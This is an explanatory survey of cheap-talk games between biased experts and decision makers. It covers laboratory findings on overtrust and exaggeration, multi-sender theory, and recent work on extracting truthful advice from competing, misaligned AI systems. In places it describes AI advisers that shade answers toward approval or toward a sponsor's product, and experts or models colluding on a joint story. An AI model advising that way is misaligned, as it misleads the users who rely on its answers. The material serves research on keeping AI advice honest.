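# What lab experiments on multiple biased experts show about extracting truth from several AIs

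## One biased expert: the baseline game and what people do in it

People who rely on AI systems for advice often cannot check it. For example, a manager might ask an AI system whether a large change to her company's software is safe to release. Reading the code herself would take weeks, so she must either act on the answer or decide without it. She may also doubt that the answer serves only her interests, because training may have rewarded the system for answers that people approve of, which are not always accurate. One natural remedy is to ask several systems and compare their answers.

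Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of problem for over forty years, with human advisers in mind. Their main tool is the sender-receiver game, a simple model in which one party knows a fact, another has to make a decision that depends on it, and the two want slightly different decisions. In a laboratory version, the experimenter knows the fact and sets the conflict of interest through the players' pay. The experimenter, unlike the manager, can therefore measure how much truth gets through and what the decision maker loses by believing too much or too little. Results from students playing for points may not hold for AI systems, but the games provide a baseline for a single adviser, and researchers have since added second advisers and used language models as players.

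### The Crawford–Sobel game

Economists call the adviser the sender. The sender knows something the decision maker does not and has a stake in the decision. The decision maker is called the receiver, who hears from the sender and then decides. The state is the fact the receiver needs to know. In an experiment, a computer draws it at random. The sender's bias is the gap between the decision the sender wants and the one that is best for the receiver. A car dealer who wants a customer to spend $2,000 more than is best for her has a bias of $2,000.

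Most of these games use cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, not binding and impossible to check. To predict what players will do, theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) note in their survey, *Strategic Information Transmission*, that cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, because the sender is ignored and the receiver has nothing to learn from the messages. The opposite extreme is full revelation, an outcome in which the receiver learns the state exactly.

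In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information a sender can convey between those extremes. In the standard version of their game, the state t is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees t and sends a message. The receiver then picks a number a and loses (a − t)², so she wants a to equal t. The sender loses (a − t − b)², where b is his bias, so he wants a to equal t + b. Both players know b.

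Full revelation is not an equilibrium for any positive b. Suppose b is 0.12 and the receiver believes every report. A sender who sees 0.40 would do best to report 0.52. If the receiver expects this and subtracts 0.12 from whatever she hears, the sender has reason to add 0.24, which gives the receiver reason to subtract more.

What does survive is vague talk. Suppose the sender says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some point x. On hearing "low" the receiver knows that the state lies somewhere between 0 and x, and her best choice is the middle of that range, x/2. On hearing "high" she picks (1 + x)/2. For the sender to use the line honestly, a sender whose state is exactly x must not care which word he uses. His ideal action, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between the receiver's two actions:

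x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.12, the line falls at 0.26, and the receiver chooses an action of 0.13 or 0.63. A sender at 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both, so he is indifferent. A sender at 0.20 wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, and a sender at 0.30 wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so neither gains by misreporting which side of the line he is on. The same is true of every other sender.

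The bias makes the two intervals very unequal. The sender is always tempted to claim a higher state than the true one, so the "high" message must cover a wide range to make that claim unattractive when the true state is near the dividing line. The same indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.48. A third interval would not fit between 0 and 1, so two is the most a bias of 0.12 permits. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two will not fit, and only babbling is left.

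Under babbling, the receiver always picks 0.5 and her average loss is about 0.083. The two-interval equilibrium reduces it to about 0.035, and full revelation would reduce it to zero. In all three cases, the sender's average loss equals the receiver's plus b² (0.014), so he too would be better off on average if he told the whole truth and she believed him. They cannot reach that outcome because, if she believed him, he would shade his reports.

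### Information falls with bias, but not as far as it should

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) had students at the University of California, Los Angeles play a simplified version of this game. The journal version, Cai and Wang (2006), became a standard reference for later experiments, but the figures here come from the working paper.

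The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender saw it and sent a message of the form "The number I received is 7", which could be false. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. She earned 110 points minus ten times the distance between her number and the state, with that distance raised to the power 1.4 so that large errors reduced her earnings disproportionately. The sender's earnings followed the same formula, except that his target was the state plus the bias. Both players saw the payoffs and knew the bias. No two people played together more than once, so they couldn't build reputations with each other.

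Cai and Wang chose four biases so that the most informative equilibrium ranged from full revelation to babbling. They used the correlation between state and message to measure how informative the senders were, between message and action to measure how closely receivers followed the messages, and between state and action to measure how closely decisions matched the true state.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | State and message: predicted / observed | Message and action: predicted / observed | State and action: predicted / observed |
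|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Every state revealed | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | {1, 3} against {5, 7, 9} | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | {1} against {3, 5, 7, 9} | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | Babbling | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

Every observed correlation falls as the bias grows, which is the theory's main qualitative prediction. But at the three larger biases, senders overcommunicated, meaning they conveyed more information than the most informative equilibrium allows. The evidence for this is strongest at a bias of 4, where the benchmark is zero. At 1.2 and 2, the gap is smaller than it looks, because the predicted figures assume that a sender who wants to be vague picks at random among the numbers he is lumping together, which lowers the predicted correlation. The predicted correlation between state and action is a fairer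 benchmark. It is 0.87 and 0.71 for these two biases, and senders beat it only narrowly.

The last column shows that at biases of 1.2 and 2, receivers' decisions tracked the truth slightly less well than equilibrium predicts, even though the messages were more informative than predicted. Receivers didn't use all the information in the messages.

Part of the reason is overtrust: receivers followed messages more than the senders' incentives justified. With a bias of 4, senders said "9" in 332 of 580 rounds. In those rounds the true state averaged 5.96, but receivers chose 6.61 on average. After a "7" the state averaged 4.07 and the choice 4.79, and after a "5" the figures were 3.25 and 4.29. Receivers did discount the messages, choosing lower numbers on average than the ones they heard, but they did not discount enough.

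This cost the receivers money. In a session that held the bias at 4 for 31 rounds, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have earned 71.6 points a round. One who believed every message would have earned 58.2, and one who gave the best reply to the senders' actual habits would have earned 76.6. The real receivers averaged 65.7, about six points less than if they had ignored the messages, even though the messages were worth about five points a round to anyone who interpreted them correctly. Across all the main sessions at this bias, senders earned more than theory predicts (36.9 points against 29.5) and receivers earned less (65.8 against 71.6).

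The loss from misplaced trust was largest when one big mistake reduced the payoff much more than several small ones. When Cai and Wang lowered the exponent from 1.4 to 1.2, and then to 1, receivers facing the largest bias earned almost exactly the equilibrium amount, although the correlations stayed well above zero.

Receivers did not improve with practice during the experiment. In the 31-round session they averaged 67.8 points in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six, with no clear trend between. Cai and Wang point to an earlier study, with 60 rounds and a public record of past play, in which senders grew cagier and receivers less gullible, so the lack of learning may reflect how little feedback their own subjects had. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese subjects, again found overcommunication in the five-state game, but the same people played closer to equilibrium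 in a version with three states, so some of the excess trust probably comes from how hard the game is to think through.

### Why senders say too much

One possible explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead, which economists call level-k thinking. At the bottom level, a sender tells the truth and a receiver believes him. A level-1 sender assumes that the receiver will believe him, so with a bias of 4 he adds 4 to the state, or says "9" if the sum would exceed 9. A level-1 receiver assumes that she faces such a sender and undoes the addition, so when she hears "5" she chooses 1. A level-2 sender expects that kind of receiver and says "9" whatever the state, and a level-2 receiver therefore ignores the message and chooses 5. Messages at that level carry no information, but they will carry some if many people reason at lower levels.

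The data show signs of this. When senders with a bias of 4 said "5", the most common true state was 1, in 44% of cases, while it was 5 in only 29%, as one would expect from people who add 4 to the true state. Cai and Wang could assign 24 of the 32 players in the long session to a type as senders. Two were truth-tellers, eight were level 1, ten were level 2, and four played the best reply to how receivers actually behaved. As receivers, only three players simply believed the messages.

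The types fit the data less neatly than those counts suggest. The higher levels are hard to tell apart, and a level-2 receiver behaves exactly as an equilibrium receiver would. The mix of types matched the observed payoffs and correlations only when Cai and Wang assumed that the unclassified players chose at random half the time. They also tried an alternative model, quantal response equilibrium, in which players hold correct beliefs about each other but make mistakes, more often when a mistake loses them few points. It also reproduced the correlations fairly well, but it predicted that senders would earn 23.5 points when they actually earned 37.4.

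One session also tested whether receivers trust senders because senders know more. If so, trust should weaken when senders know less. In that session, the sender's information was a random number 10% of the time, and behaviour hardly changed. This counts somewhat against the idea, although a sender whose information is accurate 90% of the time is still an expert.

The other main possible explanation is that people dislike lying. *Non-Fully Strategic Information Transmission*, a theoretical paper, showed that if some senders are honest or some receivers are naive, equilibrium messages become inflated but detailed. Messages in the lab follow the same pattern. But it could come from honest senders or from calculating ones who expect to be believed, and it is impossible to tell which from the messages alone.

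Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment to distinguish between the two. They recruited 240 students in Hong Kong, 160 of whom played the communication games in teams of two. Before choosing a message, each team member wrote to the other about what they expected the receivers to do, what the team should say and why. The computer then randomly picked one member's choice to carry out, so each had a reason to argue for what they thought best.

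In the main game the state was Blue or Green. When it was Blue, the same action was best for both sides and paid each 80. When it was Green, the receiver's best action paid her 80 but the sender only 10. A safe action always paid both sides 50. The sender could say "Blue", "Green" or "either". In the only equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing, plays safe and earns 50. Receivers in the experiment earned 57.6, which suggests overcommunication, meaning that senders revealed more than the equilibrium predicts.

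Senders' stated expectations explained most of their messages. In 85% of cases, the sender chose the message that would earn him the most if receivers acted as he had said they would. Only 7% of the stated expectations matched the equilibrium, in which receivers ignore every message. The most common expectation was that receivers would take messages literally. A sender who expects this has a selfish reason to say "either" when the state is Green, because a receiver who takes the message literally will choose the safe action, which pays the sender 50. The message is true, and an attentive receiver can infer from it that the state is Green, since a sender who saw Blue would have said so. Senders used it in 53% of Green cases. Financial reasons appeared in 95% of the written exchanges, and a wish to be honest for its own sake appeared in 6%.

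The 85% figure slightly overstates the support for the strategic account, because in the Blue state the honest message is also the one that serves the sender's interest. In the Green state, where the two can differ, the share of money-maximising messages drops to 70%. But most of the remaining messages were lies that did not fit the sender's own stated beliefs, and an attachment to honesty cannot explain those either. Senders told the truth against their apparent interest in only about 6% of the Green cases.

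The same students also did a task with no receiver, in which they saw two dice and reported the lower number. A higher report earned more money whatever the dice showed. They earned 50 points on average out of a possible 60, so some people gave up money to be honest. But honesty in this task did not reliably predict honesty in the game. Lafky and colleagues found a positive relationship across groups of players. Among the 78 individual senders they analysed, being truthful in the game went with a rate of truthful dice reports 25 percentage points higher, but the standard error was 14 points, so the difference is not significant by conventional standards and a modest link can't be ruled out. Concern for the receiver's welfare had no visible effect on honesty in the game. Senders told the truth about as often in rounds that counted towards the receiver's pay (81%) as in rounds that did not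 (79%).

### Numbers against ordinary language

A third explanation is the design of the experiments. Equilibrium messages are vague, such as "somewhere above 0.26", but most experiments make the sender pick a single number. A sender who cannot easily be vague may exaggerate instead, which means reporting the true number shifted in the direction of their own bias. A receiver who can guess the size of the shift then learns something about the true number. On this view, people might communicate much as theory predicts if they could use normal sentences.

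*Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) tested this with 74 subjects in Pittsburgh. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100, and the sender wanted an action either 80 or 40 above it. With a gap of 80, the only equilibrium is babbling. With a gap of 40, the best equilibrium reveals only whether the state is below −80. In three of the six sessions, senders chose a number with a slider, and in the other three they typed whatever they liked.

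Typed messages conveyed more than numeric ones, the opposite of what Minozzi and Woon had expected. The correlation between state and action was 0.47 with numbers and 0.64 with text, and the receiver's average error fell from 43.6 to 39.0. Messages in both formats conveyed less as the bias rose. So the slider does not create overcommunication, and experiments that rely on numbers may understate it.

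With the larger bias, free text raised the sender's average payoff by $1.16, from a base of about $12, while the receiver's rose by $0.14, an amount indistinguishable from zero. With the smaller bias, both gained a little under $0.40, and neither gain was statistically clear. Text mostly helped players avoid outcomes that were bad for both, since receivers more often chose an action between their own ideal and the sender's. This comparison is especially relevant to people who take advice from AI systems, because those systems also advise in ordinary sentences. Six sessions is a small sample, but the results don't support the idea that richer language mainly protects the receiver.

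### When the receiver does not know the bias

Players in all these games know exactly how far apart their interests are, unlike the manager with the software. Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, studied a game in which the receiver has to guess the expert's interests. An expert recommends project A or project B to a client. One project is worth $10 to the client and the other nothing, and she can also turn both down for an alternative of her own. An unbiased expert earns $8 if she takes either project. A biased one earns $10 for A and $5 for B. Neither type of expert earns anything if she turns both down.

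When clients knew that the expert was biased, experts falsely recommended A in 41% of the cases where B was better. When the expert was equally likely to be biased or unbiased, and clients could not tell which, biased experts did so in 56% of those cases. Some of that rise may come from practice, because every group played the treatments in the same order. More surprisingly, unbiased experts falsely recommended B in 51% of the cases where A was better, compared with 10% when clients knew they were unbiased. Recommending A looked suspicious when clients could not tell which type they faced, so unbiased experts recommended B to make a sale.

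When clients knew the expert's bias, they accepted recommendations of A only 45% of the time, although the experts were honest enough to justify 68%. This suggests too little trust, though a dislike of risk could also explain it. When the bias was hidden, clients accepted recommendations of B 72% of the time, although 66% would have earned them the most. This second gap is small and rests on four sessions of 20 people, but it suggests that clients watched for the lie a biased expert would tell and thought less about how their suspicion affected the unbiased experts.

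## What theory predicts when a second biased expert is added

With a second sender, the receiver can compare two reports. In most of the models below, both senders see the state exactly, so honest reports always match. A mismatch means that at least one sender lied, but it does not show which one. How much truth the receiver can extract depends largely on how she responds to a mismatch. The economic models assume cheap talk, as in the one-sender game. The predictions differ when senders can show evidence or when lying itself makes them worse off.

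### Two experts who lean the same way

Suppose that in the earlier game, where the state is a number between 0 and 1, both senders want an action above the state, one by 0.12 and the other by 0.20. The receiver can learn the whole truth by following the lower of the two reports. If the state is 0.40 and the second sender says so, the first gains nothing by reporting 0.52, because the receiver will still choose 0.40. Reporting less than 0.40 would lower the action, but he wants it higher. The second sender is in the same position, so both may as well tell the truth.

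Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, credits this result to Krishna and Morgan and points out that the senders can undermine it if they can talk beforehand. They can agree to report 0.52, which gives the first sender exactly the action he wants. The second would prefer 0.60 but cannot raise the action alone. Both do better than if they reported the truth, and neither has a reason to break the agreement.

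The rule also fails if the experts speak in turn. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) analysed a receiver who consults two experts, the second of whom hears what the first says. They proved that no equilibrium reveals everything. When both experts lean the same way, the receiver never gains by consulting both. In the example, the first expert can say 0.52 and expect the second to agree, because 0.52 is closer than 0.40 to what the second expert wants.

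Krishna and Morgan found that consulting both experts always helps when the two lean in opposite directions. An expert who hears an exaggeration that hurts him has a reason to contradict it, but also to overcorrect, so some information is still lost. Letting the first expert reply in a further round sometimes makes full revelation possible.

### Opposed experts and contradictory reports

Now suppose the two experts report at the same time. One wants an action 0.12 above the state, and the other wants an action 0.12 below it. The state is 0.40. The expert who wants the higher action reports 0.52, and the other reports 0.40.

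If the receiver averages the two reports and chooses 0.46, she rewards the lie, because 0.46 is closer than 0.40 to the high-leaning sender's target. Following the lower report could also reward a lie, because she would hear the same two reports if the state were 0.52 and the low-leaning sender had lied. Choosing 0.40 would then give him exactly what he wanted.

To deter both lies, she needs an action that neither liar would prefer to the truth. If the state is 0.40, the high-leaning sender prefers any action between 0.40 and 0.64 to 0.40 itself. If it is 0.52, the low-leaning sender prefers any action between 0.28 and 0.52 to 0.52. She must therefore choose 0.28 or less, or 0.64 or more.

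Battaglini proved that full revelation is possible with opposed experts exactly when the sizes of their biases add up to no more than half the range of the state. Here they add up to 0.24, and half the range is 0.5, so the condition is met. Under the same condition, two opposed experts with biases of 0.25 each could reveal everything, although either alone could convey no information.

But the receiver has to want to choose 0.28. Punishing a liar does her no good once the reports are in, so she will choose 0.28 only if she believes the state is about 0.28, even though one expert said 0.40 and the other 0.52. Standard equilibrium theory allows this belief because it requires beliefs to fit the senders' strategies only after messages that those strategies can produce. When both senders tell the truth, their reports never contradict each other, so the theorist may assign the receiver any belief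 after a contradiction. Battaglini calls such beliefs ad hoc and notes that the receiver would not need them if she could commit in advance to a response that is bad for everyone.

To see how much depends on these beliefs, Battaglini gave each expert a small chance of seeing a random wrong state without realising it. Reports can then conflict even when both experts are honest, and the receiver must interpret conflicts according to how likely they actually are. He proved that with this change, no equilibrium exists in which both experts truthfully report what they saw, whichever way they are biased. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind exists.

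Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, asked which equilibria survive under a broad class of beliefs about such noise. The surviving equilibria resemble those of the one-sender game, in that experts reveal only which interval the state lies in. They never fully reveal the state, even when the range of states is very large. The receiver does best with experts whose biases are small and opposite. For a single question, the more credible prediction is therefore that opposed experts tell her more than one expert would, but not everything.

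### Two questions at once

Many decisions depend on more than one fact. Battaglini (2002) proved that in such cases two experts can almost always reveal everything, however large their biases.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, give the example of a policymaker who must divide a fixed budget among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst and a right-wing analyst both know the best division, but the first wants more than that for education and the second wants more for the military.

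Suppose the budget is 100 and the best division is 40 for education and 30 for the military, which leaves 30 for healthcare. The left-wing analyst wants 60 for education and 30 for the military, while the right-wing analyst wants 40 and 50. Each analyst's loss is the squared gap between actual and desired education spending, plus the squared gap for military spending.

The policymaker takes the education figure only from the right-wing analyst and the military figure only from the left-wing analyst. The left-wing analyst would like to raise education spending to 60, but his report affects only military spending, where he wants the same 30 as the policymaker. If he reported 35, his loss would rise from 400 to 425. The right-wing analyst faces the same situation in reverse, so both tell the truth. They would still do so if their biases were two or three times as large.

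Biases are rarely this simple. Suppose that the left-wing analyst wants 20 more for education and 10 less for the military than is best, while the right-wing analyst wants 10 less for education and 30 more for the military. Each disagrees with the policymaker on both questions, but for each analyst she can still find a combination of the two amounts on which that analyst agrees with her.

For the left-wing analyst, the combination is 1 unit of education with 2 units of the military. What he gains from a little more education exactly offsets what he loses from the extra military spending. If the policymaker's choice departs from the best division by d of these bundles, his loss is

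(d − 20)² + (2d + 10)² = 5d² + 500,

which is smallest when d is zero. For the right-wing analyst, the matching bundle is 3 units of education with 1 of the military, and his loss is 10d² + 1,000.

Any division of the budget is a combination of left-wing and right-wing bundles. The best division, 40 and 30, is ten of each. The policymaker asks each analyst how many of his own bundles the budget should contain. If the left-wing analyst says 14 when the answer is 10, education rises by 4 and the military by 8, and his loss goes from 500 to 580.

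Geometrically, each sender can move the decision only along a line at right angles to his own bias, and the point on that line that the sender likes most is also the receiver's best decision. The two lines must point in different directions, or together they cannot reach every possible decision. The construction therefore fails only if the biases are exactly parallel, whether they point the same way or opposite ways. Opposite biases help on a single question, but here the receiver needs two experts who are biased about different things.

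Each expert answers a different question, so their reports cannot contradict each other. The receiver therefore needs no special beliefs about contradictions, and the equilibrium still holds if there is a small chance that an expert has seen the wrong state.

Battaglini also showed that, with squared losses like these, collusion fails. In the simpler version of the example, both analysts would prefer spending of 50 on education and 40 on the military to the truthful 40 and 30. To get that result, the right-wing analyst would have to overstate education and the left-wing analyst would have to overstate the military. But once the right-wing analyst has reported 50 for education, the left-wing analyst does best by reporting the true figure for the military. The proof covers only agreements that each side would want to keep, so experts who could bind themselves to a joint story might still collude.

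Noise in what the experts see does more damage than the occasional complete mistake. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes a later result of Battaglini's that full revelation is impossible, for any number of experts and questions, when every expert sees the state with some independent error. The receiver would like to reduce the error by averaging the experts' reports on each question, but she can trust each expert only on the combination of questions where her interests and the expert's agree.

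### When the reports add up to something impossible

The two-question argument also assumes that the state can take any value, but a real budget has limits. Suppose the best division is 60 for education and 30 for the military. The right-wing analyst reports 90 for education, and the left-wing analyst honestly reports 30 for the military, which makes 120 out of a budget of 100. The policymaker knows that one of the reports is false but not which one. Ambrus and Takahashi point out that her response to such impossible pairs determines whether an analyst gains by lying, so the problem of contradictory reports returns.

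In their own example, she can deter both analysts from lying by threatening to give the whole budget to healthcare, which both like less than the result of telling the truth. With the more complicated preferences above, no single budget deters both analysts once the biases are strong enough, because the left-wing analyst most dislikes spending everything on the military and the right-wing analyst most dislikes spending everything on education. Ambrus and Takahashi proved that, on a bounded set of states, full revelation survives arbitrarily strong biases only if the same possible state is the worst outcome for both senders. Full revelation remains possible when the biases are small compared with the range of states, as in the numerical example.

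They also considered a stricter requirement, that the policy should change only slightly when the experts' observations differ slightly. If there are two questions and the set of possible answers has a smooth edge, no fully revealing equilibrium meets this requirement, however small the biases are, unless they point in exactly the same direction. Under mild conditions, the receiver still learns something useful however large the biases are, unless they are exactly opposite. When biases are very large, extra rounds of conversation do not make full revelation possible.

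### Competing AI systems

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults several AI systems whose developers each want to influence what she does. The main difference from the games above is that each developer commits, meaning that before learning the state it fixes a rule for what its model will say. It does this by releasing a model with fixed parameters, which settle how the model will answer later questions about particular cases. The user learns how each model behaves by using it and seeing how it has answered others, then decides how to question the models and what to do with their answers.

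Commitment can remove the bad equilibria. Cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages are uninformative and the user ignores them. But a developer that commits to an informative model can expect the user to notice and pay attention. Whether any developer wants to make that commitment depends on its interests.

Collina and colleagues therefore impose a condition on all the developers' interests together. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility when she takes action a and the state is y, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Let U₁ to U_k be the utilities of the k developers. The condition is that there are weights w₁ to w_k, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

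| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε.

The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the developers' utilities. Some weighted average of what the developers want must come within a small error ε of what the user wants, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice, but no single developer has to want what she wants.

Their main example is a doctor who takes advice from AI systems that drug makers built or sponsored. Suppose there are two makers, A and B. Each wants the patient to do well but also gets a bonus of 0.30 when the doctor prescribes its own drug. The table gives illustrative values of the treatments for one patient, including an exercise programme that no company sells.

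| Treatment | Value to patient | Value to maker A | Value to maker B | Average of the makers | Average minus patient's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Drug B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Exercise | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

If the two drugs are the only options, the makers' favouritism cancels out. Maker B prefers the drug that is worse for this patient, but the average of the two makers' values exceeds the patient's value by 0.15 for both drugs. Setting c to −0.15 makes the match exact, so ε is zero.

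The match fails when exercise is an option, because exercise has no sponsor. The average then ranks drug A above exercise, although exercise is better for the patient. With equal weights, the best choice of c leaves an error of 0.075. The condition therefore requires comparable backing for every option, not just several competing advisers. A treatment has no backing if it has no maker or if its maker has no AI system.

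In the games with squared losses, the condition for competition between committed advisers to work is that some weighted average of their biases is zero. On a single question, biases of 0.12 above and 0.12 below meet this condition with equal weights, while two biases in the same direction never can. The two budget analysts do not meet it, but Battaglini's method still gets the whole truth out of them because it works when biases point along different lines.

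### Three guarantees for the user

Collina and colleagues compare the user's results with what she would get from one perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that wants exactly what she wants. If such an AI could lead her to the best action given everything that she and the AI know, then in every equilibrium among the misaligned developers, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with the aligned AI.

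The proof starts from equilibrium, where no developer would gain by switching to the aligned AI's policy. If any developer did switch, the user would learn her best action and take it, whoever had told her. So every developer must do at least as well in equilibrium as when she acts on the truth. The same holds for any weighted average of the developers' utilities, and one such average nearly matches the user's own utility, so she cannot be much worse off in equilibrium than if she acted on the truth. In the two-drug case, if the doctor were prescribing badly, at least one drug maker would gain by telling her more.

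Even an aligned adviser could often give the user only a rough idea of how good each option is. For this case, Collina and colleagues assume a less calculating user, who honestly reports her current estimates in each round of conversation. At the end, she is more likely to pick options that look better, but does not always pick the best-looking one. They also assume that her information adds less once she knows what the AI knows. She then gets close to the best achievable result, falling short by at most 2ε plus a term for the errors left in her estimates and another for her imprecise choice.

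Longer conversations reduce those errors, but the theorem's worst-case bound is useful only for extremely long ones. With two options and a 10% allowance for conversations that do not reach agreement, the bound on the estimation error falls below 1, the full width of the utility scale, only after 60 million rounds. Real conversations may do far better than the worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee that an ordinary one is long enough.

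Collina and colleagues need no such assumption about information if the user evaluates all the AI systems and then uses only the one that serves her best on average. In every equilibrium she again does as well as with an aligned AI, less 2ε, because any developer that switched to the aligned policy would win her as a user. The developers in this model care about what she does, whether or not she picks their product.

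This version is closest to how a company chooses a supplier, but it requires the user to know how well each system would serve her across the cases she will face. The manager who cannot check whether her software is safe would find that hard to measure.

### Tests of the convex hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of misaligned models can match a user better than any one model does. For ethical judgements, they used 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The "user" was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, prompted to judge like an everyday person who relies on intuition. Another model reworded this prompt to create 100 slightly different advisers. For films, the target was the average human rating in the MovieLens dataset, and the advisers were again 100 versions of one prompt.

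They fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest. With all 100 advisers, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single adviser on ETHICS and 71% lower on MovieLens. Allowing the weights to add up to something other than 1 increased the MovieLens reduction to about 75%. This looser fit gave weight to an average of only about 18 of the 100 advisers on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens.

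A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single adviser. This does not undermine the theorems, which rely on competition and never require the user to know the weights. But it matters to anyone who plans to pool answers without relying on competition, because the good weights came from data on what the user wanted, which a person asking for advice on a new problem may not have.

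The ETHICS test was also fairly easy, since the advisers' prompts were rewordings of the user's own. Collina and colleagues got similar results when they repeated both tests with advisers based on six distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for ethics, or an action fan and a romance fan for films. In a third test, they compared nine language models' answers with those of individual Americans in Pew Research Center opinion polls. Over a wide range of questions, weighted combinations of the models came closer to people's answers than any single model did.

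None of these advisers was trying to influence anyone, so the tests concern the condition and provide little evidence about the competition that is supposed to follow from it. To study that competition, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria of a simplified game in which the user picks one AI. The user's results were always at least as good as the theory guarantees, and sometimes much better. The simulated players were programmed to look for their best replies, which real developers may not do.

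### One model for many users

Developers rarely build a model for one person. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extended the analysis to many users with different preferences. They compared a personalised case, in which developers can give each user a different policy, with an anonymous case, in which developers must give everyone the same one. Chatbots that remember their users resemble the personalised case, while models that anyone can download, or use without an account history, resemble the anonymous one.

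Their basic condition has two requirements. Each developer's utility must split into separate parts, one for each user, and some combination of the developers' parts for a given user, with no negative weights, must come close to what that user wants. With personalised policies, every equilibrium then leaves each user nearly as well off as an aligned AI that knows everything the developers collectively know would. With a single anonymous policy, the same condition can still allow an equilibrium in which the models reveal essentially nothing useful.

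For example, suppose two hospitals face the same decision and would benefit equally from the truth. Developer P gains 1 if the first hospital learns it and loses 2 if the second does. Developer Q gains 1 if the second hospital learns it and loses 2 if the first does. If the developers can tailor their answers to each hospital, P informs the first and Q informs the second. If each developer must give both hospitals the same answers, either would gain 1 but lose 2 by telling the truth, so neither does.

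Collina and colleagues restored the guarantee for anonymous models by adding assumptions about the conversation and a stronger condition on utilities, which is that each developer's utility is close to a combination of its users' utilities with no negative weights. In polling data, with demographic groups as users and language models as developers, the errors for the stronger condition were about 40% larger than for the basic one. One new user with unusual preferences can also break the anonymous guarantee for everybody else, while the personalised guarantee continues to hold for the original users.

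### What experiments can test

These theorems differ in how much the receiver must know about the senders' interests. Battaglini's policymaker needs to know the direction of each expert's bias, though not its size, and the experts must know that she does. They do not need to know each other's preferences in full. *Revelation in multisender cheap talk* (2019) proves that when full revelation is possible despite limits on the available policies, it can also survive some uncertainty about the biases. Experimenters can test how much knowledge people need by hiding or revealing the biases. With a single expert, hiding the bias made even unbiased experts give misleading advice.

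The theorems also assume that receivers draw the right conclusions from what they hear. Cai and Wang's receivers often failed to do this with one sender, and a second sender makes the task harder. On a single question, the receiver must resist averaging the two reports. On two questions, she must ignore part of what each expert tells her and combine the rest. Vespa and Wilson (2016) later tested this skill in the laboratory.

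Finally, an equilibrium only means that no sender can gain by changing its strategy alone, so senders might still gain by coordinating. Two experts who lean the same way can defeat the rule of following the lower report by agreeing on what to say, and the guarantees for AI users assume that each developer chooses its policy separately. Experimenters can relax this assumption by letting senders talk to each other first or by pairing the same senders repeatedly. AI systems may not be independent even without an agreement, for example when two models come from the same developer.

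## Laboratory results when experts advise on a single question

Receivers in the laboratory have gained much less than theory predicts from hearing two experts with known, opposite biases on a single question. In theory, the receiver should gain from hearing both and can sometimes learn everything. How much receivers actually gain depends on what they know about the experts' biases and on how far the experts contradict each other.

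### Why a second opinion may add nothing

Minozzi and Woon (2019), in *The limited value of a second opinion*, ran a cheap-talk game in which the senders spoke in turn. Some receivers heard one sender and others heard two. The treatments varied the size of the senders' biases and whether paired senders were biased in the same direction or in opposite directions.

In theory, a second sender should help only if his bias is opposite to the first sender's. In the experiment, receivers did no better with two opinions than with one, whichever way the second sender was biased. They learned more than equilibrium predicts, as receivers with a single sender usually do. They learned about the same amount in every treatment, although the senders' messages differed.

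Minozzi and Woon suggest that this happened because senders exaggerated in a simple way and receivers saw through it. Suppose the state is 50 and the sender wants an action 20 higher. He reports 70, which would get him what he wants if the receiver believed him. She knows his bias, so she subtracts 20 and chooses 50. A second sender's report only confirms that number, whichever direction he is biased in. If he wants an action 20 lower, he reports 30 and she adds 20. If he wants an action 30 higher, he reports 80 and she subtracts 30.

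This behaviour is not an equilibrium, because a sender who expects the receiver to discount exaggeration has reason to exaggerate more. *Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game* (Minozzi and Woon, 2018) tested whether planning ahead would lead people to reason this way. A single sender could say only "high" or "low" about a number from −100 to 100. Some senders chose the word after seeing the number, while others set the cutoff between the two words in advance. The senders who planned ahead were more naive. Receivers' average error was about 6 points lower with them when the bias was 30, and 12 points lower when it was 60. Simple exaggeration is therefore fairly persistent, at least when there is one sender.

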